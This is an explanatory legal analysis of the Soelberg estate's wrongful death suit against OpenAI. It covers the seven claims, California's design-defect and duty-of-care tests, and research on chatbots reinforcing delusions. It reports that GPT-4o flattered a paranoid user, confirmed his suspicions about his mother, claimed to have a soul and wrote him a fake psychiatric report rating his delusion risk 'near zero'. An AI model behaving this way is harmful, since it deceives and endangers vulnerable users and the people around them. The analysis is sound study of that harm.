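# Wrongful death and negligence claims in the Soelberg estate's lawsuit against OpenAI

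## The deaths, the lawsuit and its seven claims

*Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* is a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco about the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. In the months before, he had long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Emily Lyons, the administrator of his estate, sued the company on 29 December 2025. She contends that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI took too little care in designing and releasing it, and that the deaths would not have happened without it.

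ChatGPT writes its replies with a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow others. The version Soelberg used ran on GPT-4o. The estate relies mainly on rules that courts developed for physical goods such as machines and drugs, and how well those rules fit a conversation with a computer is still an open question.

### Soelberg's decline and the deaths

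Most of what is publicly known about Soelberg's life comes from The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025). The newspaper's reporters analysed nearly 23 hours of video he had posted online, read 72 pages of police reports and interviewed friends and neighbours. They did not have his full chat log. The estate's account is in its complaint, which its lawyers quote at length in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*.

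The estate calls Soelberg's life before 2018 "normal, even idyllic", and the Journal's account is consistent with that. According to the Journal, he grew up in Greenwich, Connecticut, a wealthy suburb of New York, studied at Williams College and earned a business degree at Vanderbilt University. He then worked in programme management and marketing at Netscape, Yahoo and EarthLink. He was married for 20 years and had a son and a daughter.

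The marriage ended in 2018. By the Journal's account, Soelberg moved in with his mother in Old Greenwich that same year, but Greenwich Free Press' *CT Office of Chief Medical Examiner* (2025) dates the move to 2019. Police reports starting in late 2018 record heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts, including one attempt in 2019. Several people told the police that he was threatening to harm himself or others. His former wife sought a restraining order in 2019, and Greenwich police arrested him twice that summer, the second time after someone reported a man ramming parked cars. He was out of work from 2021 on. In 2023 he had several operations on growths in his jaw that his doctors could not explain, and friends raised money because he had no health insurance. Police arrested him again in February 2025 on charges that included drunk driving. The last police report before the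 killing, made in March, was of Soelberg screaming in public. His mother had told friends that she wanted him to move out.

Much of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The estate's lawyers describe him in the complaint as already "mentally unstable" when he began using the chatbot, and they argue that ChatGPT made an existing illness far worse.

The timeline is less certain than the estate's account suggests. The complaint says Soelberg's conversations with GPT-4o began in early 2025. The Journal found that he first mentioned AI on his Instagram account in October 2024, in videos comparing several chatbots. In December 2024 he told a childhood friend that he had a "connection to the divine", and ended the friendship when the friend would not accept it. So he held at least one of his grand beliefs before the months the estate relies on, although he may already have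 been using ChatGPT. In the chats he made public, the delusions grew markedly from May 2025. In July he posted more than 60 videos, most showing his ChatGPT conversations. By then he was calling the chatbot "Bobby" and treating it as a friend, and its replies had repeatedly endorsed his suspicions, including those about his mother.

The figure of "hundreds of hours" of conversation comes from the estate. The Journal's 23 hours of video neither confirm nor contradict it, because they show Soelberg scrolling through finished chats, not how long he spent writing them. OpenAI told the Journal that ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. In the public chats, the reporters found that it did so in one context, when it suggested that he reach out to emergency services after he said someone had poisoned him.

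On 5 August 2025 Greenwich police went to the house to check on the residents' welfare and found Adams, who was 83, and her son dead. The police statement in Greenwich Free Press' *Greenwich Police Identify Two Deceased Individuals in Shorelands* (2025) gives the date officers found the bodies. The estate alleges that both died on the same day, and nobody appears to dispute it. On 8 August the state's medical examiner ruled Adams's death a homicide, caused by blunt head injury and neck compression, and Soelberg's a suicide. Police said that he had beaten and strangled her, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

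It is therefore settled that Soelberg killed his mother and himself, but the estate's account of why he did it is an allegation that rests on the chats. In a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Lyons asserts that ChatGPT "convinced Mr. Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him". The medical examiner had no reason to consider whether it did. The public chats make it plausible that ChatGPT strengthened the belief, but the last exchanges that the Journal describes date from about three weeks before the deaths, and any exchanges from the final days are not public.

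### The parties and the court

The plaintiff, Lyons, is suing as administrator of the estate, not for herself. A probate court appoints an administrator, usually because no will names an executor, to collect a dead person's property, pay the debts and pass on the rest. That property includes any legal claims the person could have brought.

Hagens Berman's *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation* lists five corporate names as defendants: OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI OpCo LLC, OpenAI Holdings, LLC and OpenAI Group PBC. These probably refer to fewer than five organisations. The caption of a later suit against the company, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), lists OpenAI Foundation as the new name of OpenAI, Inc., and OpenAI Group PBC as the new name of OpenAI OpCo. Plaintiffs often name every entity in a corporate group at the outset because outsiders can rarely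 tell which one designed the product, which sold it and which holds the money.

Lyons is also suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and up to ten employees and ten investors under the name John Doe, the usual placeholder for people a plaintiff cannot yet identify but hopes to name once the defendants hand over documents. Lyons is not suing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, but the bank acting as executor for Soelberg's mother did sue it in the separate Adams case, which the bank filed in a California state court on 11 December 2025.

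A civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and which legal rules the defendant broke, and asks the court for specific orders. The plaintiff must later prove the allegations with documents and testimony, usually by showing that they are more likely true than not. Before any evidence comes in, the defendant may ask the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that the plaintiff would lose even if every alleged fact were true.

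In its first motion in the Lyons case, on 10 March 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because it duplicated proceedings in state court, as Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026) reported. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, allowing the suit to continue, but he did not decide whether any of the seven claims is sound.

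All seven claims arise under state law, and federal courts mainly hear disputes about federal law or cases that qualify for diversity jurisdiction. Lyons almost certainly filed on the second basis, which covers disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. It exists to spare out-of-state parties a court that might favour the locals. In diversity cases, federal law treats an estate's administrator as a citizen of the dead person's home state, here Connecticut. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

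In a diversity case, the judge follows federal rules of procedure but applies state law to the claims themselves. Seeborg wrote in his April order that federal courts often handle negligence and product liability questions, including ones about new technology. The estate invokes at least one California statute by name, but because both deaths happened in Connecticut, the parties could still argue over which state's law governs some of the other claims.

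### The seven claims

Courthouse News lists seven causes of action, a cause of action being a legal ground on which a court can grant a remedy. Put as the estate would put them, they are:

1. Strict liability for design defect: ChatGPT was dangerous because of the way OpenAI designed it, so OpenAI must pay for the harm however careful it was.
2. Strict liability for failure to warn: OpenAI sold ChatGPT without an adequate warning of a danger that it knew about or could have known about.
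3. Negligent design: a reasonably careful company would have designed the chatbot differently.
4. Negligent failure to warn: a reasonably careful company would have told users about the danger.
5. Breach of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a California statute: OpenAI did business in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent way.
6. Wrongful death: Soelberg's heirs should receive compensation for what they lost when he died.
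7. Survival: Soelberg could have sued OpenAI for the harm he suffered before he died, and his estate may carry on that claim in his place.

The Adams complaint and the one Kristie Carrier filed in San Francisco in June 2026 over the death of Alice Carrier contain the same seven claims.

Design and warning each appear twice in the list because strict liability and negligence require different proof. Under strict liability, the jury looks at the product. If a ladder's design makes its rungs snap under a normal load, the maker pays for the broken leg, even if its engineers were conscientious. Under negligence, the jury looks at conduct, and the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. Lyons alleges, for example, that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its internal safety protocols before it released GPT-4o.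 If she can prove that, it would be directly relevant to negligence. The strict liability design claim could in principle succeed without it, provided she shows that the finished chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

The difference is smaller for warnings. Nobody can warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered, so even the strict version depends partly on what the maker could have known. Seeborg wrote in April that failure to warn depends on the defendants' knowledge of the risk, "actual or constructive". Constructive knowledge is what a company ought to have known, whether or not anyone there did. He added that the risk of a user harming himself may differ from the risk of a user attacking someone else. If so, the estate has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the particular danger that killed Soelberg, not just that its chatbot had some bad effects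 on some people.

The UCL lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the estate accuses OpenAI of "the practice of psychology without a license", an accusation that looks suited to the UCL claim. The estate also seeks additional safety measures in the chatbot's design, the kind of change that courts can order under the UCL.

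The wrongful death and survival claims determine who may recover damages when the injured person is dead. They depend on the other claims to establish that OpenAI is liable for something it did. Older English and American law generally ended a personal injury claim when the victim died and gave the family nothing for the loss, so a wrongdoer could be better off killing someone than injuring him. Legislatures changed this with two kinds of statute. A survival statute passes the dead person's own claim to the estate. A wrongful death statute gives the heirs a new claim for their own loss, such as the loss of a parent's support and company.

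If a jury found that a defect in ChatGPT's design caused Soelberg's suicide, the survival claim would cover what he suffered or lost before he died, and the wrongful death claim would cover what his heirs lost through his death. Neither claim could succeed if the jury rejected all the product and negligence claims. The federal case centres on Soelberg's death, as Daily Journal notes, while the Adams case centres on his mother's. Her killing is still mentioned throughout the estate's complaint because the estate's lawyers present the two deaths as the outcome of a single delusion.

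The estate and OpenAI disagree mainly about who is responsible when a person acts after long conversations with a chatbot. The estate blames the product's design. It argues that ChatGPT agreed with its users and remembered what they told it, and that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger of such a product to a paranoid man and those around him. OpenAI's first motion in the Lyons case dealt with the overlap with the Adams case, but its position in comparable litigation gives a fair idea of its answer. A woman has sued the company in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. That defence does not fully apply here, because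 the Florida plaintiff is suing over a crime that a user committed against other people, while Soelberg's estate is suing over what the chatbot allegedly did to him. OpenAI can still argue that the decision to kill was Soelberg's, and it can use that argument against his own claim, which the estate inherited.

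## The estate's case that ChatGPT was defectively designed

For the design claims, the estate has to show what was wrong with ChatGPT itself. As Hagens Berman summarises the complaint, the estate's lawyers name six defects:

1. ChatGPT accepted users' false premises and elaborated on them instead of challenging them.
2. It did not recognise or flag signs of paranoid psychosis.
3. It had no safeguard that automatically ended conversations when they put identified people at risk.
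4. It had features meant to maximise engagement, which were designed to create psychological dependency.
5. Its human-like manner encouraged emotional bonds that displaced real relationships.
6. Its sycophantic replies validated users' beliefs whether or not those beliefs had any connection to reality.

The second and third are missing safeguards, comparable to a saw sold without a blade guard. The rest mostly describe tendencies in how ChatGPT talks. Such tendencies usually come from training and from the text the model processes when it replies, rather than from a rule an engineer wrote, so they are harder to explain to a jury than a missing safeguard.

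### How the alleged defects could arise

After a language model learns to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on human preferences. People rate or compare its answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they liked more probable. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) notes that people tend to prefer answers that agree with what they already believe, and that they may value comfort over accuracy. A model trained on enough of these ratings becomes agreeable in general. That does little harm to someone who wants help with a cover letter, but it can be dangerous for someone who believes his family is plotting against him.

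The estate lists flattery and acceptance of false premises separately, and some experimental evidence supports separating them. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) had human raters score chatbot replies to a delusional user from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour. GPT-4o averaged 2.13 for accepting the delusion as true but only 1.00 for praising the user. A company could therefore train a chatbot to stop praising users and still have one that confirms delusions.

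In one exchange that Hagens Berman reproduces from the complaint, Soelberg wrote that his gifts were for God's glory. ChatGPT called him "my brother in the Light" and added a passage headed "Divine Cognition", about a thousand people walking down a street. It told Soelberg "That person is you" about the only one who stops to study the wires overhead, connects them to surveillance and links them to "a divine directive".

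Soelberg's own message in that exchange may matter more, because he wrote that he had "kept resisting" ChatGPT's statements that he was a genius with supernatural powers of observation. If that is accurate, ChatGPT was supplying a delusion that he resisted for a time. That would support the estate's allegation that the chatbot first confirmed his suspicions and later suggested new ones on its own. But the message is his recollection, and he had told a friend about a "connection to the divine" in December 2024. Only the earlier chats could show whether he or ChatGPT raised the idea first.

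Long conversations make agreement more likely. Before each reply, a model processes the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window, and adapts to its patterns. The original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, and GPT-4o's was roughly thirty times larger. When most of the text in the window treats a conspiracy as fact, a reply that does the same becomes a natural continuation, and the model's safety training has less effect.

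Nicholls and colleagues measured this drift. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with a later OpenAI model. The team then sent the same 12 test messages to five models, after giving them either no transcript, the first 50 turns or the whole conversation. GPT-4o's average risk score, again out of 3, rose from 0.77 with no transcript to 1.50 with the first 50 turns and 2.12 with the whole conversation. Its safety score, which covers responses such as challenging the delusion or suggesting outside help, fell from 0.71 to 0.15.

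That experiment used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The 2025 versions were more sycophantic, according to Nicholls and colleagues, so the chatbot Soelberg talked to may have done worse. The figures are a rough guide to what Soelberg would have seen, because the team collected only one reply to most messages and used OpenRouter, a third-party service for developers, instead of the ChatGPT app.

ChatGPT's memory feature extends the same problem across conversations. It stores details from earlier chats and supplies them to the model in later ones, which would normally start without them. Someone who opens a new chat may think he is getting a second opinion when the model is using information from the first. The estate alleges that ChatGPT accumulated Soelberg's ideas in this way and built on them, and that he came to treat it as a "trusted confidant" while his family remained unaware of the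 danger.

There is less direct evidence about memory than about long chats. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had various models write new replies at each point. They then counted behaviours linked to delusions, such as endorsing one. GPT-4o showed these behaviours at a rate of 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations, most of which were with GPT-4o. Much of the gap arose because the researchers had deliberately picked harmful passages. They suggest that the lack of memory in their tests may also have contributed, but they did not test this.

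Recognising psychosis is a different kind of task, since a single message may look harmless. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages, one for each day, from a stressed and isolated man sliding towards psychosis, and sent them to 15 models. GPT-4o engaged with the man's suspicions on their own terms for three weeks, and began to treat his situation as a possible mental health problem only on day 22. It advised him to step away from the chatbot on one of the 30 days.

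A safeguard that ends dangerous conversations would also have had difficulty here because the public chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself, as Fortune reported. A filter looking for threats would probably have found nothing in them. To protect Suzanne Adams, OpenAI would have had to treat growing suspicion of a named person as a danger sign. A psychiatrist could reasonably do that, but software doing it for hundreds of millions of people would also interrupt many users who are merely angry with a relative. The chats from the final days, which are still private, could make this defect much easier or much harder to prove.

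The allegations about dependency and human-like manners concern the relationship that forms over this time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. These claims and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Whether such messages kept people talking, or people who talked for longer prompted more of them, cannot be determined from the logs alone. ChatGPT used similar language when it assured Soelberg that it was with him "heart and soul".

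The estate goes further by alleging that OpenAI designed engagement features to create dependency. It would need internal documents or testimony to prove that purpose, although the strict liability claim may not require such proof.

### California's two tests for a design defect

California courts use two tests for defective design, and a plaintiff can win under either. Both come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which the operator of a construction loader sued its manufacturer over his injuries.

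Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff first shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and disadvantages would have been.

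The shift in burden is unusual and could help the estate a great deal. The California Supreme Court reasoned that the manufacturer knows most about why it chose a design. OpenAI has the training records and test results for GPT-4o and knows which alternatives it considered. If jurors could not decide whether the design's benefits outweighed its risks, OpenAI would lose on that point.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court narrowed the consumer expectations test. A driver had injured her ankles when a collision pushed a wheel into the floor of her car. The court explained that jurors can rely on consumer expectations only when people know from everyday experience the minimum level of safety to expect from a product. Ordinary drivers know that a car should not explode while stopped at a traffic light, but not how its frame should behave in a particular kind of crash. To judge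 the frame's design, a jury has to weigh risks and benefits, usually with the help of experts.

These rules apply to the estate's strict liability claim if California law governs it and if ChatGPT counts as a product, which OpenAI disputes.

### The "Delusion Risk Score" under each test

Soelberg asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation. According to the complaint, ChatGPT produced what looked like a medical report and put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero". The report ended with a "Final Line" that read, "He believes he is being watched. He is." ChatGPT added that any error lay in trying to measure him "with the wrong ruler".

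Under the consumer expectations test, the estate argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions" and so endanger his family. People who know nothing about language models can still see what is wrong with an invented psychiatric report that supports a paranoid man's belief that his persecutors are real. The use was also foreseeable, because companionship and therapy are, according to Nicholls and colleagues, increasingly prominent uses of chatbots. Soelberg's request suggests that he had some doubt about his own state of mind, and a reader could take the reply as an expert's answer to that doubt.

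OpenAI will probably rely on *Soule*. It can argue that chatbots are too new for the public to have settled expectations about them, and that many users know chatbots make things up. How reliably a model can detect delusions, and how many false alarms that would cause, are technical questions. A judge could accept these arguments about the failure to recognise psychosis over months of chat and still let jurors use their own experience to assess the fake report. The estate's chances under this test improve if it ties its case closely to particular exchanges, such as the one that produced the fake report.

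Under the risk-benefit test, the result depends heavily on what the jury takes "the design" to be. If it is ChatGPT's readiness to assess a user's own sanity, OpenAI would struggle to justify it, because the benefit is slight and the potential harm is grave. With a safer design, ChatGPT would reply that it cannot diagnose anyone and suggest a doctor, and novelists and students could still ask for sample reports about imaginary patients.

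OpenAI would have a far stronger case if the design were instead taken to be an agreeable assistant that adapts to each user, since that is much of what people value in ChatGPT. The estate could respond with two figures cited by Nicholls and colleagues: OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its report of more than 900 million users. Together those figures would mean about 630,000 people. Some of them would have such symptoms anyway, so the figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, only that a product of this size can be expected to have vulnerable users.

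The burden shifts to OpenAI only after the estate has shown that the design caused Soelberg's death. One false report is probably not enough to show this, so the estate will need to present it as typical of what ChatGPT told him over months. GPT-4o responded similarly in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues. When the fictional Lee wondered, after the full conversation history, whether he was unwell, the model replied that "we are on the right track".

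### Whether a safer design was possible

The estate's simplest argument for a safer design is that ChatGPT already took some of the necessary precautions on other topics. Its lawyers allege that when people showed symptoms of mental illness, the chatbot neither encouraged them to seek help nor ended the conversation. Soelberg's public chats are consistent with this. ChatGPT suggested emergency services for the supposed poisoning but did not treat his belief in it as a possible symptom of mental illness.

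Nicholls and colleagues found the same gap. When the fictional user proposed to stop his psychiatric medication, GPT-4o advised him to consult the doctor who prescribed it. But it also accepted that the drugs were dulling his perception of the simulation, and offered to help him record what he noticed without them. OpenAI had presumably trained the model to be careful about medication, but that training did not lead it to question his reason for stopping.

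Psychosis-bench, a test built by Au Yeung and colleagues, compares how models respond to the same 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each. The user in each script moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then to a dangerous plan. Half the scripts state the delusion and plan openly, and half only hint at them. An AI judge scored the replies from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for endorsing or amplifying it. GPT-4o averaged 1.08. Its successor GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after the deaths, averaged 0.42, and Claude Sonnet 4, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, averaged 0.26. GPT-4o never suggested outside help in 8 of the 16 conversations, compared with 3 for GPT-5 and 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

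Later OpenAI models beat GPT-4o in all four experiments:

| Experiment | What it measured | GPT-4o | Later OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | Confirming delusions (0 to 2) | 1.08 | GPT-5: 0.42 |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Risky behaviour (0 to 3), average over all histories | 1.51 | GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.12 |
| Moore and colleagues | Rate of delusion-linked behaviours | 50.3% | GPT-5.4: 15.6% |
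| Sterna and colleagues | First day the model treated the problem as clinical | Day 22 | GPT-5.1 Instant: day 7 |

The improvement is large, and it shows that long conversations don't have to make a chatbot more dangerous. In the experiment with Lee, GPT-5.2 Instant and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely as the history grew. They seem to have treated the earlier delusional talk as a warning sign. But in tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 supported delusions more often and discouraged violence less often when given more of the earlier conversation.

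But these models came out too late to prove the estate's case on their own. California jurors ask whether a safer design was feasible when the manufacturer made the product, and Soelberg was using GPT-4o in the first half of 2025. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also generally bars a plaintiff from using a company's later improvements to prove that the earlier design was defective, although a judge may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

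Evidence from models that existed at the time is less clear. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and it did best on psychosis-bench. Yet in the 30-day script it was one of four models that never treated the man's beliefs as a clinical problem, most likely because Sterna and colleagues used a slower and subtler decline, closer to Soelberg's. A model that does well over psychosis-bench's 12 fairly pointed messages may still fail over several months.

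GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released before GPT-4o, may be more useful to the estate. Moore and colleagues found delusion-linked behaviours at a rate of 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 50.3% in GPT-4o. If the difference is real, OpenAI replaced a safer design with a more dangerous one and could hardly argue that the earlier design was infeasible. But GPT-4 Turbo still had safety problems, discouraging violence or self-harm in only 13.2% of the replies that the researchers checked for such discouragement.

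The estate could propose particular changes to ChatGPT, such as a refusal to assess a user's sanity or a memory feature that does not store persecutory beliefs as facts. It does not need to point to a whole alternative model. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports a further experiment, in which adjusting a chatbot's replies according to a running score of the delusional language in the user's messages substantially weakened the spiral. A chatbot can also be built to end a conversation automatically. In the study by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 did this on the last day instead of answering. Anthropic had introduced that ability to protect the model, not the user, and the model used it only after 29 days of conversation, so the study is weak evidence that such a feature would have worked in time.

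Each of these changes has drawbacks, which OpenAI can argue should be weighed against the benefits. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the scripted user's problem as clinical on day 3 and advised him to disengage from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues call this premature medicalisation. It might drive away someone who is anxious or eccentric and has nobody else to talk to. The GPT-5.1 models had the opposite problem. They recognised the crisis and offered comfort, but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Designers have not settled how a chatbot should treat such a user. That helps OpenAI defend a cautious choice between imperfect options, but it does little to defend a reply that put a paranoid man's risk of delusion near zero.

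### Tracing a reply to the design

OpenAI may also object that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular design choice. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes this as an open legal question, because a language model's answer does not come from "specific, pinpointable programming" and traditional defect analysis may require a more precise explanation than anyone can give.

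The objection is correct about individual sentences. A model's reply depends on billions of numbers set in training, everything in the context window, and usually some chance in choosing each word. The same model can behave quite differently from one conversation to another. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants graded 20-turn conversations between ChatGPT and a simulated user. One praised a GPT-4o chat for "de-escalating, encouraging sleep", while another noted that about halfway through a different chat it "started going insane and feeding into the user's delusions".

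A design can be defective because of how often it produces a dangerous result. A trial can show that a drug damages livers more often than the alternative, even though doctors may be unable to say why it damaged a particular patient's liver. Researchers test chatbots in much the same way, by sending the same user messages to different models and counting how often each one endorses a delusion. When GPT-4o does so far more often than another model, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and someone who talks to GPT-4o for months will almost certainly receive many such endorsements.

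The objection is stronger against the estate's separate list of defects. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in training data, safety training and much else, so comparing them shows that one was safer but not which feature made it safer. A jury could not use the comparison to work out how much of the harm came from memory and how much from sycophancy. OpenAI could find out by running the same conversations with memory on and off, or with versions of the model from before and after a change in training. The estate will presumably ask for any such tests when the two sides exchange evidence.

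How much this matters depends on the legal test. Under the consumer expectations test, jurors can find that ChatGPT was less safe than people would expect without knowing why. Under the risk-benefit test, the estate has to connect an identifiable part of the design to Soelberg's death before OpenAI has to justify the design. The estate would be sensible to define that part broadly, as a system that kept agreeing with a delusional user over months, and to use the six defects to explain it.

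That makes the full chat log especially important. Soelberg chose which conversations to post, and he may well have preferred the ones in which ChatGPT agreed with him. If ChatGPT often challenged him in the rest of the log, the quoted chats would look like exceptions, but if it almost never did, the estate would have evidence of a pattern.

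## The estate's case that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn

To prove negligence, the estate must show that OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty of reasonable care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused harm of a kind it should have foreseen. The chat log can show what ChatGPT told Soelberg, but the claims depend on what OpenAI's staff knew about conversations like his and what they did about them, which the log can't show.

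Negligence is in some ways harder to prove than a design defect. The burden of proof stays with the estate, whereas under the risk-benefit test for design defects it can shift to OpenAI. Under California's standard jury instructions on negligence, jurors weigh what the designer knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. If GPT-4o had a danger that no careful company would have discovered, OpenAI could lose the strict liability design claim and still win on negligence.

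Negligence also covers conduct that is not part of the product, such as cutting a test short or keeping a model in service after its problems are known. A negligence claim doesn't require ChatGPT to be a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. If they refuse, the estate will have to rely mainly on negligence.

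### Whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty of care

The judge decides whether a duty exists, and the usual framework in California comes from Justice Peters's opinion in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). Nancy Christian had told her landlords that a tap handle in her bathroom was cracked, but she did not tell her guest James Rowland, who injured his hand when it broke. The California Supreme Court started from section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, under which everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others. A court should make an exception only after weighing several factors, which the Supreme Court of California has repeated in later cases. Applied to a chatbot and a delusional user, they come out roughly as follows:

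- **Foreseeability of the harm.** A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are psychotic, and it takes little imagination to see that agreeing with their delusions could hurt them.
- **Certainty of the injury.** Soelberg died, so this is not in doubt.
- **Closeness of the connection between the conduct and the injury.** This is the estate's weakest point, because Soelberg's own acts came between ChatGPT's replies and the deaths.
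- **Moral blame.** Much depends on what OpenAI's managers knew. The estate accuses the company of putting profit ahead of its users' safety.
- **Preventing future harm.** Only the developer can change how the model responds, so a duty would fall on the party best able to act.
- **The burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community.** OpenAI can argue that fear of lawsuits would make chatbots evasive with everyone who mentions a worry or an odd belief.
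- **Insurance.** OpenAI can insure against such claims or absorb them more easily than a user's family can, although the market for insuring this kind of risk is young.

Keating, a scholar of tort law, treats these factors as a guide for cases where the parties dispute whether a duty exists. The state's Supreme Court made clear in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a case about a lorry parked beside a motorway, that the factors concern a whole category of conduct. The judge would therefore ask whether companies that offer chatbots to the public should be exempt from ordinary care towards users whose delusions the chatbot may worsen, rather than whether OpenAI should have noticed Soelberg in particular. An exemption that broad would be hard to justify.

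OpenAI has a better argument if it can describe the case as a failure to rescue. California law generally does not require anyone to protect a person from a danger someone else created, unless they have a special relationship, such as therapist and patient. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the court held that the *Rowland* factors can limit a duty but cannot create one where no such relationship exists.

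The estate therefore needs to show that OpenAI created or increased the danger. But Steve Berman, the founder of Hagens Berman, which represents the estate, said in a statement published by the firm that the creators must "implement safeguards for public use, especially for high-risk individuals". That sounds like a duty to protect people who were already in danger. Judge Seeborg's wording in April would serve the estate better. He wrote that the question about Soelberg's suicide is whether the model "encourages delusions, paranoia, and self-harm" in a way that caused it.

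In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man who had killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering free or religious counselling. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT, like the pastors, offered comfort and was never presented as treatment.

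The comparison works only if ChatGPT's failing was that it did not send Soelberg to a doctor, but the estate alleges much more. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the estate alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT told Soelberg that he had uncovered a plot to fake an alien invasion, that his love had given the program a soul, and that his friends were trying to kill him. If he received those messages, OpenAI's product added to the danger, and the ordinary duty of care should apply. I expect a judge would find a duty on those facts, but I am less certain about replies that merely failed to help.

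### What OpenAI allegedly did wrong

The estate's best-known accusation is that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety protocols before it launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. There is public evidence of rushing. In July 2024 The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. According to Fortune, the Adams complaint similarly alleges that the company shortened months of testing to beat Google to market by a day.

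This evidence fits Soelberg's case less well than it first appears. The testing described by the Post was meant to catch catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Even if it had taken three months, it would probably not have included a long conversation with a paranoid man. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name, so the model Soelberg talked to in 2025 differed somewhat from the one staff had rushed out the year before.

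OpenAI's conduct in spring 2025 may be more damaging. On 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The company explained on 2 May that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. It also admitted that its release checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

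A company that knows of a risk and does not test for it cannot easily argue that it took reasonable care. But the faulty update was in full use for only a few days, and the delusions in Soelberg's public chats grew most clearly from May onwards, after OpenAI withdrew it. The estate would have to show that the version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault, and that a careful company would have dealt with it before August. OpenAI promised in May to check for sycophancy before future releases, but it kept GPT-4o in service for three more months.

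OpenAI can answer that retiring a model also has drawbacks. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the old model back for subscribers within days. A jury could take the objections as proof that people valued GPT-4o or that some had become too attached to it.

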